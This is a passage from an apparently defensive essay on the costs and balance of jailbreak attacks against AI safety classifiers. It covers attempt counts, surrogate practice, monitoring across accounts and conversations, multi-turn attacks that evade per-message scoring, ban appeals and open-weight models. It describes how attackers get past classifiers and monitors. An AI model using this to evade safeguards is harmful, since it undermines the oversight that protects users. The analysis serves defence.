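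Other errors make the estimates too high. The automated grader missed about 24% of the successful answers that people identified, so some working jailbreaks probably went uncounted. A better starting point also helps. On Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

### Counting requests instead of dollars

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring attacks by the number of requests they send to the target model. Any attacker without access to the model's internals has to send requests, and anyone running a test can count them. Computation is harder to compare, because outsiders don't know how much a private model uses. Companies also restrict requests through quotas, abuse detection and suspensions.

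The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. Against one small Llama model, one attack succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests within five attempts each, and another on 43.5%. With 100 attempts, the first reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%. If a study reports only the final success rate, the second attack looks stronger, even though it tends to need more attempts and so gives a company more chances to stop it.

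He and colleagues also counted calls to the attacker's own language model. The attack that sent the fewest requests to the target, about four on average, called the attacker's model many times to prepare them. A surrogate likewise lets an attacker make fewer live attempts by doing more work in private, and most attackers would accept that trade because the private work costs so little.

The strongest attack in the study succeeded on 85% of harmful requests to GPT-5 within 20 attempts per request. If every attempt were equally likely to work, each would have about a 9% chance. A 5% risk of a ban after each failure would then reduce the success rate from 85% to about 63%. The real chances vary by request, so this is only a rough conversion, but it shows how a defender can use the number of attempts to add the effect of monitoring to a laboratory result.

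Request counts still treat flagged and unflagged attempts alike, and the comparison by Debenedetti and colleagues shows that this can be misleading. They also note that their measure leaves out the price of access and the work of writing attack templates. If a study reported dollars, total requests and flagged requests, each company could estimate the cost of an attack under its own rules.

### Monitoring across interactions

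In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had beaten leading classifiers for about $330 and $210. However, the attack ran on accounts exempt from bans, and it raised so many flags that the institute recommends monitoring across interactions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows what such monitoring can find. It describes campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Individual requests could look harmless, but Anthropic noticed the same narrow requests arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, some with identical timing and shared payment methods. One campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it.

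It also shows how hard L is to raise. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reselling service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. These operations sent millions of requests, but a careful attacker who has practiced on a surrogate might send only a few. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, which could help when an attacker moves between companies.

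Monitoring a single user over time has a similar weakness. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a system meant to stop people from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions by looking for connections among a user's requests. Until enough requests have accumulated, the system assesses each one separately. It also resets its records from time to time, which gives a slow attacker a limited opening.

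A monitor that scores conversations badly may miss an attack even when it sees the whole conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm from message to message. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those, compared with 15% of the others. In many attacks, every message was polite and the harm lay in the story the messages built together. Adding up scores for separate messages can't detect this kind of harm, however long the conversation is.

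More monitoring also means more wrongful bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and an update to the same page lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. In those six months, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because many honest users may never appeal and many fraudulent ones have no reason to. The totals also include bans for other reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

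### What happens when both sides invest more

Cheap classifiers let attackers and defenders do more with the same money. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* treats better tools for finding software flaws in the same way, as an increase in both sides' investment. In its simplest model, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to have

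A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that still work. Suppose there are 1,000 ways past a classifier and both sides find the same number.

| Found by each side | Still usable by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 200 | 160 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 800 | 160 |
| 950 | 48 |

At first, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker, because two independent searches rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found more than half of the 1,000 flaws, the defender has fixed most of the ones the attacker finds. But an attacker who needs only one flaw still has plenty. Each side would have to find 999 flaws before the attacker could expect to have fewer than one that still works.

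Safety classifiers probably belong near the top of this table, because there may be almost endless ways to get past them. Retraining can also create new mistakes, which the model leaves out. If classifiers do belong near the top, making the search cheaper for both sides helps attackers first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. A defender could shift the balance this way by building the surrogates an attacker would build, at under a dollar each, and fixing whatever gets past both them and the real classifier. The mistakes that the surrogates share with the real classifier therefore also let the defender predict what an attacker's practice will find. Monitoring could shift the balance further, because the attacker has to confirm discoveries on the live system and risks a ban each time, while the defender can test its own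 classifier freely.

There is some evidence that investing in safeguards makes models harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The UK AI Security Institute's testers broke the first in about 10 minutes with a known attack, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. Davies attributes the difference to targeted spending on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. But the institute had broken every model it tested, and its methods had improved along with the defenses. Davies also cautions that time is a rough measure of an attack's difficulty.

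The investment has been uneven, which gives attackers gaps to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological weapons but 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Timm and colleagues' expert found ten biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.5's predecessor and none in Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher. An attacker who needs help with a particular subject can't always exploit such gaps, but can try the same question on another company's model.

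### How the balance differs between defenders

A large laboratory has the most to gain from cheap classifiers. It can keep its classifier private, use probes on activations that outsiders never see, and look for patterns across millions of accounts. It can also spread the larger costs over more requests. The earlier estimates of $83,000 for expert labels and $60,000 for human testing come to about 0.014 cents per request for a service with a billion requests, and 14 cents for one with a million. It can plausibly keep t low and raise d, though requests sent through cloud platforms and resellers are harder to connect.

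A small firm running a published guard model is in a much worse position. If it uses the guard unchanged, an attacker who has practiced on the public copy at the same threshold will get past it on the first live attempt, leaving only the main model's own refusals. Monitoring failed attempts achieves little in this case because there are hardly any. The firm should therefore spend first on making its classifier different from the public copy, by fine-tuning it on private examples. The change has to be large to matter, because with d at 5%, reducing t to 0.33 still leaves the attacker a 91% chance of success.

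A small firm has other options. A bank's chatbot can refuse anything unrelated to banking, which a general chatbot can't do without annoying most of its users. If the firm's customers are known businesses, they can't easily replace a banned account. A firm that builds on a large laboratory's hosted model may also get the laboratory's safeguards, which are likely to be better than the firm's own on dangerous subjects.

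Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and leave out the classifier. There is no account to ban, so d is zero and the attacker can keep trying until something works. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of their harmful test requests. A free classifier released with such a model can still help an honest company protect its own users. Open-weight models also limit what a large laboratory's safeguards can prevent, since an attacker they stop can switch to an open model if it is capable enough for the task.
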